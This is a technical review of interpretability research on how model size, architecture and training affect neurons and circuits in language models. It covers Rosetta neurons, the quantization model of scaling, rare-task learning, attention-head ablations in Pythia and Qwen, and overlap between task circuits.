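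Isolating a feature brings a benefit of w_r·log(1 + s_r). Because of the logarithm, cleaning up a very noisy reading helps much more than cleaning up a good one. The sum of the scores s_r cannot exceed κN, where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant, because the activations have limited total variance and every neuron has some noise.

The best allocation is the one where a little more isolation would bring the same benefit for every feature that has any. This means that w_r/(1 + s_r) is the same for all of them. If r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out, it follows that

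s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest.

The sum of these scores grows roughly as r₀^β. Since the sum has to equal κN, r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed isolation score grows at the same rate, so α = 1/β, which is less than 1.

For example, if β is 2 and r₀ is 10, the first feature has a score of 99, the fifth has 3 and the tenth has 0. If a feature needs a score of at least 3 for its neuron to match across models, five features qualify. Doubling r₀ to 20 takes slightly more than four times as many neurons and raises these scores to 399, 15 and 3, so ten features qualify. The number of qualifying features grows more slowly than the number of neurons because most of the extra isolation goes to the five features that already qualified.

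Isolation and matching are linked because each model mixes the remaining features in its own way. If a feature has score s in both models, the predicted correlation between its two neurons is s/(1 + s), or 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.99 for a score of 99. In simulations with artificial features, the matching procedure recovered exponents close to 1/β. This confirms that the procedure counts what it should under the theory, but it isn't evidence that real networks allocate neurons this way.

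The model also takes β as given. It explains why growth should be slower than proportional, but not why α should be 0.6 rather than 0.9. Dravid and colleagues say the next step is to derive the law from how training changes a network.

### Cleaner neurons in narrower subjects

In this model, already isolated features become cleaner as the network grows, while an increasing number of less important features remain mixed together. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the *Neuron Polarization Effect* and looked for it in real models.

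For language models, the researchers measured how similar each neuron's output direction was to the direction of every token in the vocabulary, then computed the excess kurtosis of those similarities. Excess kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme and zero for a bell curve, so a high score means the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens. The average score of Rosetta neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the average for other neurons was close to zero at every size.

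For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons with a single feature rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. GPT-5.4 makes mistakes as a judge, but when it had to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

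The matching itself produces some of the gap between the two groups. A neuron that mixes five features in proportions specific to one model will rarely have a close match in another, so the matched group is bound to look more selective. The change with size is more informative because the same matching rule applies at every size. Both measures are still indirect. Dravid and colleagues described Rosetta neurons as "increasingly monosemantic" in the June 2026 abstract, but in the December version they wrote only that the trend is "consistent with increasing monosemanticity".

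Rosetta neurons in larger models also respond to more specialised text. For each neuron, the researchers found the 20 passages that activated it most and sorted them into code, mathematics, formal and scientific writing, general prose, and conversation. They then divided each category's share of these passages by its share of the whole text collection. In Pythia, code and mathematics became more over-represented as model size grew, while general prose and conversation declined. Qwen2.5 showed the same shift towards code and mathematics. Random samples of other neurons did not show this shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so more exposure to code cannot explain the shift there.

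Rosetta neurons can be narrow. The researchers used the activation of one in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6 per cent of the text. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of JavaScript functions it found with the share of its choices that were right. Another neuron in the same layer, which also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09.

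Larger models have more neurons that recur in other models, and a growing share of these neurons deal with narrow subjects. The number of broad neurons can still rise. For example, if general prose made up 40 per cent of the top passages for 1,000 Rosetta neurons in one model, and 25 per cent for 10,000 in a larger model, the equivalent number of broad neurons would rise from 400 to 2,500.

A small fraction of neurons can also have a large effect on a model's predictions. In Pythia-160M, Dravid and colleagues switched off the 2,672 neurons that matched neurons in GPT-2, about 7 per cent of the total. This worsened the model's predictions much more than switching off the same number of other neurons from the same layers. They report this for one small model, so it is unclear whether the shrinking fraction is equally important at 30 billion parameters.

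### Learning skills in order of frequency

The shift towards code and mathematics fits an older idea, that models learn common skills first and larger models add rarer ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. The quanta are ranked by how often they are useful, and the k-th is useful with probability proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant. If each takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters learns the first n quanta, with n proportional to N. The part of its error that training can remove then falls as N^(−a). This would explain why performance improves smoothly with size even if individual skills appear suddenly.

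Michaud and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a fairly definite width, but the average error fell smoothly as width increased.

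The evidence from language models is weaker. The error of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequency of skills should fall with their rank at a slope of about −1.08. To estimate the real slope, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways, assuming that each group reflects one skill. The sizes of the groups had a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the prediction but also with quite different values.

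If the model is right, most of the skills a larger network adds are rarely useful. Suppose a small network has learned 1,000 skills and a network ten times as large has learned 10,000. With a slope of −1.083, the 10,000th skill is useful about a twelfth as often as the 1,000th. The first 1,000 skills cover about 46 per cent of the occasions on which some skill is useful, and the next 9,000 raise this to only 56 per cent. Nine tenths of the larger network's skills, and of the parameters devoted to them, would be absent from the smaller one, but the 1,000 shared skills would still account for most of the occasions on which the larger network has a useful skill.

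Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that predictions for most tokens improve gradually with size, which would mean either that each prediction depends on many quanta or that there are no separate quanta. They also acknowledged that scale might completely change what networks learn, instead of adding quanta from a fixed list.

Another doubt concerns the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of separate skills but compares it with a "domino" model, in which a model starts learning one skill when it finishes another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites further work in which broad training provides the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. This matters for generality because adding a rare skill as a separate unit makes a model more specialised, whereas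 a model can learn a new combination of common skills by reusing parts it already has.

### A test with rare tasks

When only larger models learn a rare task, the reason might be their size or the greater amount of data they usually see. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training models of different sizes on the same data and controlling how often a new task appeared in it.

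They began with a theory of a simple network that has to learn many tasks through a shared layer of N units. They proved that the best such layer keeps the N features with the highest *utility*, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. A feature that contributes 0.5 to a task making up 10 per cent of the data has a utility of 0.05, while a feature that contributes 1 to a task making up 0.25 per cent has a utility of 0.0025. A narrow network will drop the second feature even though it contributes more to its own task.

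The theory also suggests how this happens during training. Each example changes the parameters in proportion to the network's remaining error on it. A wide network soon learns the common tasks well, so they then cause only small changes. What it has learned from a rare example therefore survives until the next one. A narrow network always has some error left on the common tasks, so they keep overwriting what it has learned about the rare task.

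Huang and colleagues then trained open OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models differed mainly in width. The researchers inserted examples of one of two invented tasks into the text. For these tasks, they chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a number from 0 to 99, which the model was not told. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a third token indicating whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition task, it had to predict the token for the last two digits of the sum. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers held back half to check whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised examples.

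The frequency of the inserted task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and did well on examples they had never seen. Only the larger models learned the rule for addition, and they needed frequent examples to do so.

To test whether forgetting was responsible, the researchers kept the total number of comparisons fixed but changed their spacing. A model might see one comparison in each batch, or 100 together in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to worse performance. When the comparisons came every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned from each set.

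They also measured whether ordinary text pushed the neurons most involved in the comparison task in the same direction as the task did. They used cosine similarity, which is 0 when two directions are unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches (± 0.09), so ordinary text kept disturbing these neurons at random. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged under 0.0001 (± 0.02).

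This is good evidence that size by itself lets a model learn rarer tasks, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues do not claim that it fully explains why larger models do better, and they suggest that making a task more frequent may be cheaper than making the model larger. The experiment also gives little information about reuse. In the theory, no two tasks share any features, so reuse is impossible. The invented tasks use an order that appears nowhere in ordinary text, so a model would have had to learn at least that order from scratch. Most rare skills in real text, such as converting between two old currencies, are much closer to things a model already does.

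### Features that neuron matching misses

The most serious objection to the shrinking fraction is that features do not need neurons of their own. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the measured match. If one model has a separate neuron for each feature and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, even the best-matched pairs of neurons have a correlation of only 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features, although both models represent exactly the same features.

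They confirmed this in small artificial networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks with different random starting numbers arranged their shared features so differently that almost no neuron had a match above 0.5. After the researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate the features, the match rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because those networks shared few features.

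Liu, Issa and colleagues found a similar problem with measures that compare whole patterns of activity (*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, 2026). If two networks store the same n features in m neurons, each with its own random arrangement, their similarity score is about m/(m + n − 2). With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the score is about 0.09. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they have more neurons. Liu and colleagues did not study matching by best partner, so their formula cannot be applied directly to Rosetta neurons, but the cause of the error is the same.

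Dravid and colleagues' explanation of their law strengthens this objection. In their mathematical model, they assume that separately trained models of similar size have roughly the same features. The fraction of matched neurons falls in that model because a smaller proportion of neurons is devoted to a single feature, so two networks could share every feature and still follow the law. The law is therefore solid evidence about how features are distributed among neurons, but much weaker evidence that larger models have less in common. Dravid and colleagues accept that Rosetta neurons are not "a map of all shared computation", since models may also share circuits, attention heads or directions spread over many neurons. To find out whether the shared fraction of features also falls, researchers would need to match the features that sparse autoencoders find and know how many features a larger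 model holds.

The other objection is that recurrence between models is different from reuse between tasks. The matching procedure does not involve tasks, so the fraction of Rosetta neurons could fall whether reuse inside each model increases or decreases, or because circuits simply grow with model size. The ablation in Pythia-160M comes closest to testing reuse, but it measured the effect on text in general. Switching off the same neurons at several model sizes, and measuring the damage to many tasks separately, would show whether the neurons that recur are also the ones that different tasks depend on.

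## The view that design and training matter more than size

Some researchers think that a model's design and training mainly determine how many parts a mechanism uses, how much the mechanism changes from one input to another, and whether other models have it. If they are right, an apparent effect of size could disappear once researchers hold design and training constant.

Much of the evidence concerns *concentration*, or how few parts a model needs for a task. Concentration differs from generality, since a task may depend on one attention head that does nothing else, or on fifty heads that all serve many tasks. Concentration still matters for interpretability, because a circuit with two heads is easier to find and explain than one with a hundred.

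### Attention heads that share keys and values

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention predicts concentration better than the model's parameter count does. An attention head computes three short lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query, and adds up all the tokens' values in proportion to their weights.

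In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In *grouped query attention*, several heads share keys and values but keep separate queries, so they can still attend to different tokens. Developers use this design because a model generating text has to store keys and values for every earlier token, and sharing them saves memory.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 heads but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

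### Three circuits in two families

The models did three tasks. In the name task, they had to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the recipient's name, Anna. In the repetition task, they had to continue a repeated pattern of random tokens. In the fact task, they had to recall facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh switched off attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, until the model lost 80 per cent of its performance.

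| Model | Heads to break name task | Heads to break repetition | Heads to break fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family predicts these numbers much better than size does. Qwen2.5-7B has five times as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B, but its repetition circuit broke after 6 ablations, compared with 22 for Pythia-1.4B. The Qwen results were also more stable when the set of facts changed. The fact column covers only facts that every model in the family knew. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the Qwen counts stayed at 1, but the count for Pythia-6.9B fell from 93 to 4.

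Size still had some effect within each family. The repetition task took more ablations in the larger Pythia model than in the smaller one that could do it, and more in the two larger Qwen models than in the smallest. But here too, the ablated heads were a smaller share of all heads in the larger Pythia model, at 2.7 per cent compared with 5.7 per cent in the smaller one.

The largest effect of size was on where Qwen2.5 models recall facts. In the 0.5B model, the most important head was in layer 4 (the first layer is layer 0), and switching off all the attention in the first layer cut accuracy by 36 per cent. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head was in the first layer, and switching off that layer's attention cut accuracy by 97 and 93 per cent. The most important head for the name task also moved, from the last layer to the first. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition. But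 the paper tested only three sizes, so the change could be gradual between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations the smallest model needed for facts, giving eight in the text and one in the results table. Even if the change is gradual, it occurs within one model family, so it supports the view that size matters.

### Whether attention design is the cause

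The ablation counts for Qwen and Pythia are in different units. As Venkatesh explains in an appendix, ablating a shared set of values in Qwen disables all six or seven heads in the group. Each ablation in Pythia disables only one head. If the six ablations that broke repetition in Qwen2.5-7B were in six different groups, they disabled 42 heads, more than the 28 that had to be disabled in Pythia-6.9B. Shared values create a single point of failure, but that does not show that fewer heads take part in the task.

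The location of the Qwen circuits raises another doubt, because switching off the first layer can damage almost everything a model does. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu switched off five random first-layer heads in another model, OLMo 1B, and the model's accuracy at continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, fell by an average of 58 points. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu switched off all the first-layer heads in a 51-million-parameter model, and its error on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 3.96.

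The first layer of the larger Qwen models may therefore be needed for every task, which would explain why it was critical for both names and facts. As a control, Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers, which did no harm, but this cannot distinguish a fact circuit from a layer that every task needs. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text after ablating heads in the first layer would distinguish the two.

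The results for Pythia also depend on the test. In Venkatesh's name task, Pythia-1.4B favoured the right name by an average margin of only 0.41, or odds of about 3 to 2. On Xu's sentences, the smaller Pythia 1B had a margin of 4.0, or odds of about 55 to 1. Xu also found a compact repetition circuit in Pythia 1B, where ablating six heads had the full effect and ablating three had 94 per cent of it. Pythia 1B got only 4 per cent of Xu's sequences right before ablation, so this result is not directly comparable with the 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B, but it does show that standard attention does not always spread this task over dozens of heads.

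Finally, Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention. The prompts for facts also differed, with questions for Qwen and unfinished sentences for Pythia. Venkatesh thinks grouped query attention is the simplest explanation but acknowledges that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without it.

Another design that compresses and shares keys and values provides some support for this view. In a model of this kind, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found that all five heads that continue repeated patterns were in a single layer, whereas earlier work on standard attention had found such heads in several layers. The paper hypothesises that the sharing favours this arrangement.

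A circuit can also be concentrated in a few layers but spread across many attention heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares how two models with about 7 billion parameters each count objects in pictures. Qwen2.5-VL uses a narrower band of layers than LLaVA-1.5, but far more heads within that band.

### Comparing numbers in six models

A study of more model families found a similar contrast between Qwen and other models. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters whether one four-digit number was greater than another. Four were Qwen models, and the others were Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered at least 98 per cent correctly.

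To find the heads responsible, the researchers repeated each question with the two numbers swapped, which changed the right answer from yes to no, and copied one head's activity from the first run into the second. A score of 1 means the copying fully restored the first run's answer, and 0 means it had no effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and the next highest scored 0.07.

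Along the two directions in which the model's activations varied most, the "yes" and "no" cases overlapped before layer 24 but were clearly separate after it. This suggested that the two heads create the signal instead of passing it on. Strengthening or weakening the main direction in either head's output shifted the answer steadily and often reversed it. In the other Qwen models, one or two heads had the same role, always about two thirds of the way through the layers.

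In Llama 3, the cases were already separate by layer 13, before the highest-scoring head in layer 15. In Gemma 2, they began to separate around layer 18, before the highest-scoring head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that these models make the comparison earlier and spread it over many components.

The head scores support this less clearly than the activations do. In Llama 3, the best head scored 0.23 and the second best 0.09, a sharper drop than in Qwen2.5-7B, where they scored 0.22 and 0.13. The argument therefore depends mostly on where the cases separate in the activations. Plots of the two directions of greatest variation can miss a small signal, so Qwen models might make part of the comparison earlier than the plots suggest.

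If the difference between families is real, size is unlikely to explain it, since Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Grouped query attention cannot be the whole explanation either, because Llama 3 also uses it, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 does too. The remaining candidates are training and other details of design, which the Qwen models largely share.

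### Different mechanisms at the same size

Xu's study of OLMo 1B comes closer to holding size constant. It compares three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. All three gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on almost every prompt in the name task, but they depended on different kinds of attention heads.

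In Pythia, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy from 90 to 8 per cent. Ablating the same kind of heads in OLMo did not lower accuracy. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the repeated name and suppress it, and ablating those lowered accuracy by 32 points. In OLMoE, the largest drop, 18 points, came from ablating heads that attend to the right name and copy it. Xu tested three more tasks, which made twelve combinations of task and model. No two combinations had both the same main kind of head and a similar effect from ablating it.

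Models of similar size can do the same task differently, and chance may be part of the reason, along with design and data. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times with the same design and data but different random starting numbers. All six versions learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used a different set of heads. One relied on the first layer and the others mainly on later layers. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are each a single training run, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that circuits in Pythia that look different can perform the same computation.

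Some mechanisms seem to depend on training more than others. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu followed Pythia, OLMoE and OLMo, three models at the billion-parameter scale, through training. Attention heads that continue repeated patterns appeared within about the first 2 per cent of training in all three. The share of heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever the text, rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo. Xu describes the comparison of Pythia with OLMo as isolating the effect of the training text, but OLMo also trained on ten times as many tokens.

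The effect of size can differ between model families. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how deeply a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, changes a model's internal activity. In Qwen2.5, the score rose from 3.6 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 17.9 per cent at 7 billion, then levelled off at about 20 per cent by 72 billion. In Llama models, it rose from 35.7 per cent at 3 billion to 64.2 per cent at 70 billion. The smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, therefore scored higher than the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion.

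But a model's family does not always predict its internal organisation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* grouped tasks by how well each task's circuit performed the other tasks. Across the five models tested, the similarity between groupings had no simple relationship with model family or parameter count.

### When a finding should carry over to another model

If neither size nor family is a reliable guide, researchers need another way to judge whether a mechanism they find in one model will also exist in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes each model as a combination of architecture, starting parameters and training data. Researchers then have to work out which of these must be similar for two models to share a mechanism.

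It also depends on what "the same" means. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two models may correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They develop at the same point in training.
- They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- They have the same connections to other parts.
- They correspond to the same region or structure in the space of the model's weights or activations.

A finding may carry over in some of these ways but not others. The attention heads that continue repeated patterns meet the first four criteria fairly well. Trott thinks these heads are good candidates for a mechanism that many models share, because they work directly with sequences of tokens and clearly help to predict the next one.

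Trott then tested two of the criteria, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with each size trained from nine random starts. At 16 points in training, Trott gave the models ten short stories and measured the share of its attention each head gave to the previous token. Each model's score was that of its highest-scoring head.

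The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every Pythia model tested, after about 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Their position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 from some random starts and in layer 4 from others.

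Size made a small but consistent difference. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. This is partly evidence against the view that design and training matter more than size, because all the models had the same general design, data and recipe. But some of the difference in the peak may come from the method, since the top score tends to be higher when there are more heads, and Pythia-410M has 384 heads while Pythia-70M has 48. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and acknowledges that this does not show what they contribute to the model's predictions.

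### What a fair test of size would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer, attention design and fine-tuning. They would need several random starts at each size to measure how much results vary by chance. They would also have to use the same prompts, ablate the same kind of unit, and choose tasks that even the smallest model can do. Pythia-160M cannot continue Venkatesh's repeated patterns, so researchers cannot tell from its result whether small models have compact circuits for that task.

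Researchers comparing models of different sizes would have to decide what to hold constant. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, the larger ones get fewer tokens per parameter. Models also differ in shape. Bayat Makou and colleagues list Pythia-1B with 16 layers of 8 heads each and Pythia-410M with 24 layers of 16, so the larger model has only a third as many heads. Researchers who count heads could easily mistake an effect of shape for one of size.

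Trott's experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it covers a very simple behaviour in small models. The closest study of complete circuits is Tigges, Hanna and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which covers Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For four tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They also examined in detail how models with at least 160 million parameters do the name task, and found that all of them used much the same method. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a third set copies the remaining name.

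Circuits in larger models had more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. In larger models, the set of components in a circuit also changed less during training. This suggests that, within one model family, size affects how many components carry out a method more than which method the model uses. However, the tasks were simple enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of methods.

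Xu's results for Pythia 1B are also hard to reconcile with the account of Tigges and colleagues, who found that the heads that copy the right name are central to the task. When Xu ablated the heads that attend most to that name, accuracy rose by 7 points. Both studied the Pythia family, so the disagreement cannot come from design or training data. The two studies chose and tested heads differently, and such differences in method may also explain some of the apparent differences between model families. Researchers could separate the effects of size, design and measurement by training Venkatesh's matched models, with and without grouped query attention, at several sizes and analysing them all with one method.

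## Do different tasks run on the same circuits?

How much the circuits for different tasks overlap depends heavily on the unit researchers count. In models of two to four billion parameters, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks overlap a great deal, even when the tasks are unrelated, but circuits made of single neurons hardly overlap.

### Two tasks in GPT-2

A common criticism of early circuit studies was that each explained a single artificial task. If a model handled every task in its own way, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this with the name task. They found much the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters) as earlier work had found in the smallest version of GPT-2. In this circuit,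 *suppression heads* steer the *mover heads* away from the repeated name, so the mover heads copy the other name.

They then analysed a second task, Colored Objects. The model reads that a table holds, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. The wording and grammar have little in common with those of the name task, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

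For each task, the researchers kept the attention heads with the largest effects on the answer. The two circuits shared 25 heads. Four belonged only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit, so the overlap was 25/32, or 78 per cent. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 4 per cent. The circuits differed mainly in the signal that reaches the mover heads. In the name task it marks the name to ignore, and in the colour task it marks the object in the question.

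The suppression heads were active in the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. This may be why the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time, although it always answered with one of the three colours. To test this, the researchers forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. Three of the four were suppression heads, and the other lowers the probability of whatever word it attends to.

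The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads attended, so this is not a practical repair. The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself that the tasks share a connection, because the fourth head directly makes the wrong answers less likely and raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent on its own. The change in the mover heads is better evidence. If the suppression heads work as they do in the name task, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours, and they did, by 8.7 per cent on average. A connection found in one task therefore also worked in another.

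Merullo and colleagues suggested how model size might matter. GPT-2 Medium may identify the object the question is about in a layer too late for the suppression heads to use the information. A deeper model might identify it earlier and so reuse the heads it already has, or it might have extra suppression heads in later layers. Merullo and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Six tasks and two kinds of unit

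Two tasks are too few to show whether a shared head belongs to a common method or is needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues also traced effects only between attention heads, so their 78 per cent figure leaves out the MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani included MLP blocks and compared six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used Qwen3 4B and both the base and assistant-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

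For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked a model's units by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this for components and for single MLP neurons, using two gradient-based methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
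|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's top units that belong to the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average overlap between two tasks' circuits | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

A model uses mostly the same components for different examples of a task, such as two addition problems, but these component circuits are not specific to the task. Under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance almost exactly as much as ablating the task's own. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points, but this came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was close to zero.

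For neuron circuits, by contrast, ablating a task's own neurons did much more harm than ablating another task's, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. These results held when the researchers set the ablated units to their average values instead of zero.

The choice of search method affected overlap more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Much of the measured overlap may therefore come from how a method ranks components. This also means researchers can't look for a trend with model size by combining overlap scores from studies that used different methods.

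### What overlapping MLP blocks mean

In a model with few components, counting whole blocks can make overlap unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. The top 10 per cent for a prompt is about 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, an overlap of 0.85, whatever the tasks are. Ablating such a circuit also switches off almost every MLP block, which would damage performance on nearly any task. In this case, neither the high overlap nor the small specificity gap is evidence of a shared algorithm.

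The Gemma models are the smallest of the five and had the highest overlap, probably because they have few attention heads that could take the place of MLP blocks in the circuit. Qwen3 4B is larger but also has many more heads, with 1,188 components in total, so its lower overlap doesn't show that overlap falls with model size.

In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are about 4 per cent of the components but make up as much as 41 per cent of a circuit. All six tasks shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks do work that any task needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge or turning tokens into a more useful form, but they did not analyse the blocks.

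They examined the three shared attention heads. One attends mostly to the start of the prompt. Another, in layer 15, is a better candidate for a general mechanism. It gave 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47 per cent to the true and false values in logic problems, and 47 per cent to the names in the name task. A head that picks out the important words in many tasks would be worth explaining, but its attention alone does not show what it contributes to the answer.

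Within the MLP blocks, the tasks mostly used different neurons. In every model, the neuron circuits for any two tasks had an overlap of at most 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions. This suggests that the tasks use the same blocks but different algorithms. However, even two addition problems have few important neurons in common, so the low overlap is weaker evidence of different algorithms than it appears.

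The neurons that do recur may also reflect the wording of the prompts more than the method used to solve the task. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For the name task, ablating the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each prompt's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific.

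Only addition clearly had components of its own. When the researchers ablated only the components that addition did not share with the comparison task, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost an average of 25 per cent.

### Circuits made of connections

Researchers can also compare the connections between components. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* did this for ten tasks in five models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks separate what the model has to do from how the input is written. In one, the model calculates expressions like 2 × 1 + 3. In another, it does the same calculations with the numbers and operations written as words. In a third, it is given the expressions in symbols and only has to write them out in words.

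Vocabulary did not determine the circuit, since calculating with digits used a circuit similar to the one for calculating with words, while writing out an expression in the same digits used a different one.

Arithmetic and language circuits were largely separate, even for two tasks with a similar structure. One was to find which part of an expression to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence.

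Li and Subramani, by contrast, found that the components for addition and for science questions overlap heavily. The two results are compatible, because two tasks can use the same components and connect them differently.

### Circuits in larger models

The five models in Li and Subramani's study are too similar in size, and too different in design, to reveal a trend with size. Tigges and colleagues studied a much wider range of sizes within the Pythia family. They found that larger models had larger circuits but used much the same method for the name task. That method also persisted through training, even when the components that carried it out changed. They concluded that a circuit found in a small model can be informative about a larger one.

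This is good news for interpretability, but it doesn't show whether different tasks reuse the same components. If a circuit grows from 20 components to 60, the additional 40 might serve many tasks or only one. Tigges and colleagues analysed each task separately, so their results do not distinguish between these cases.

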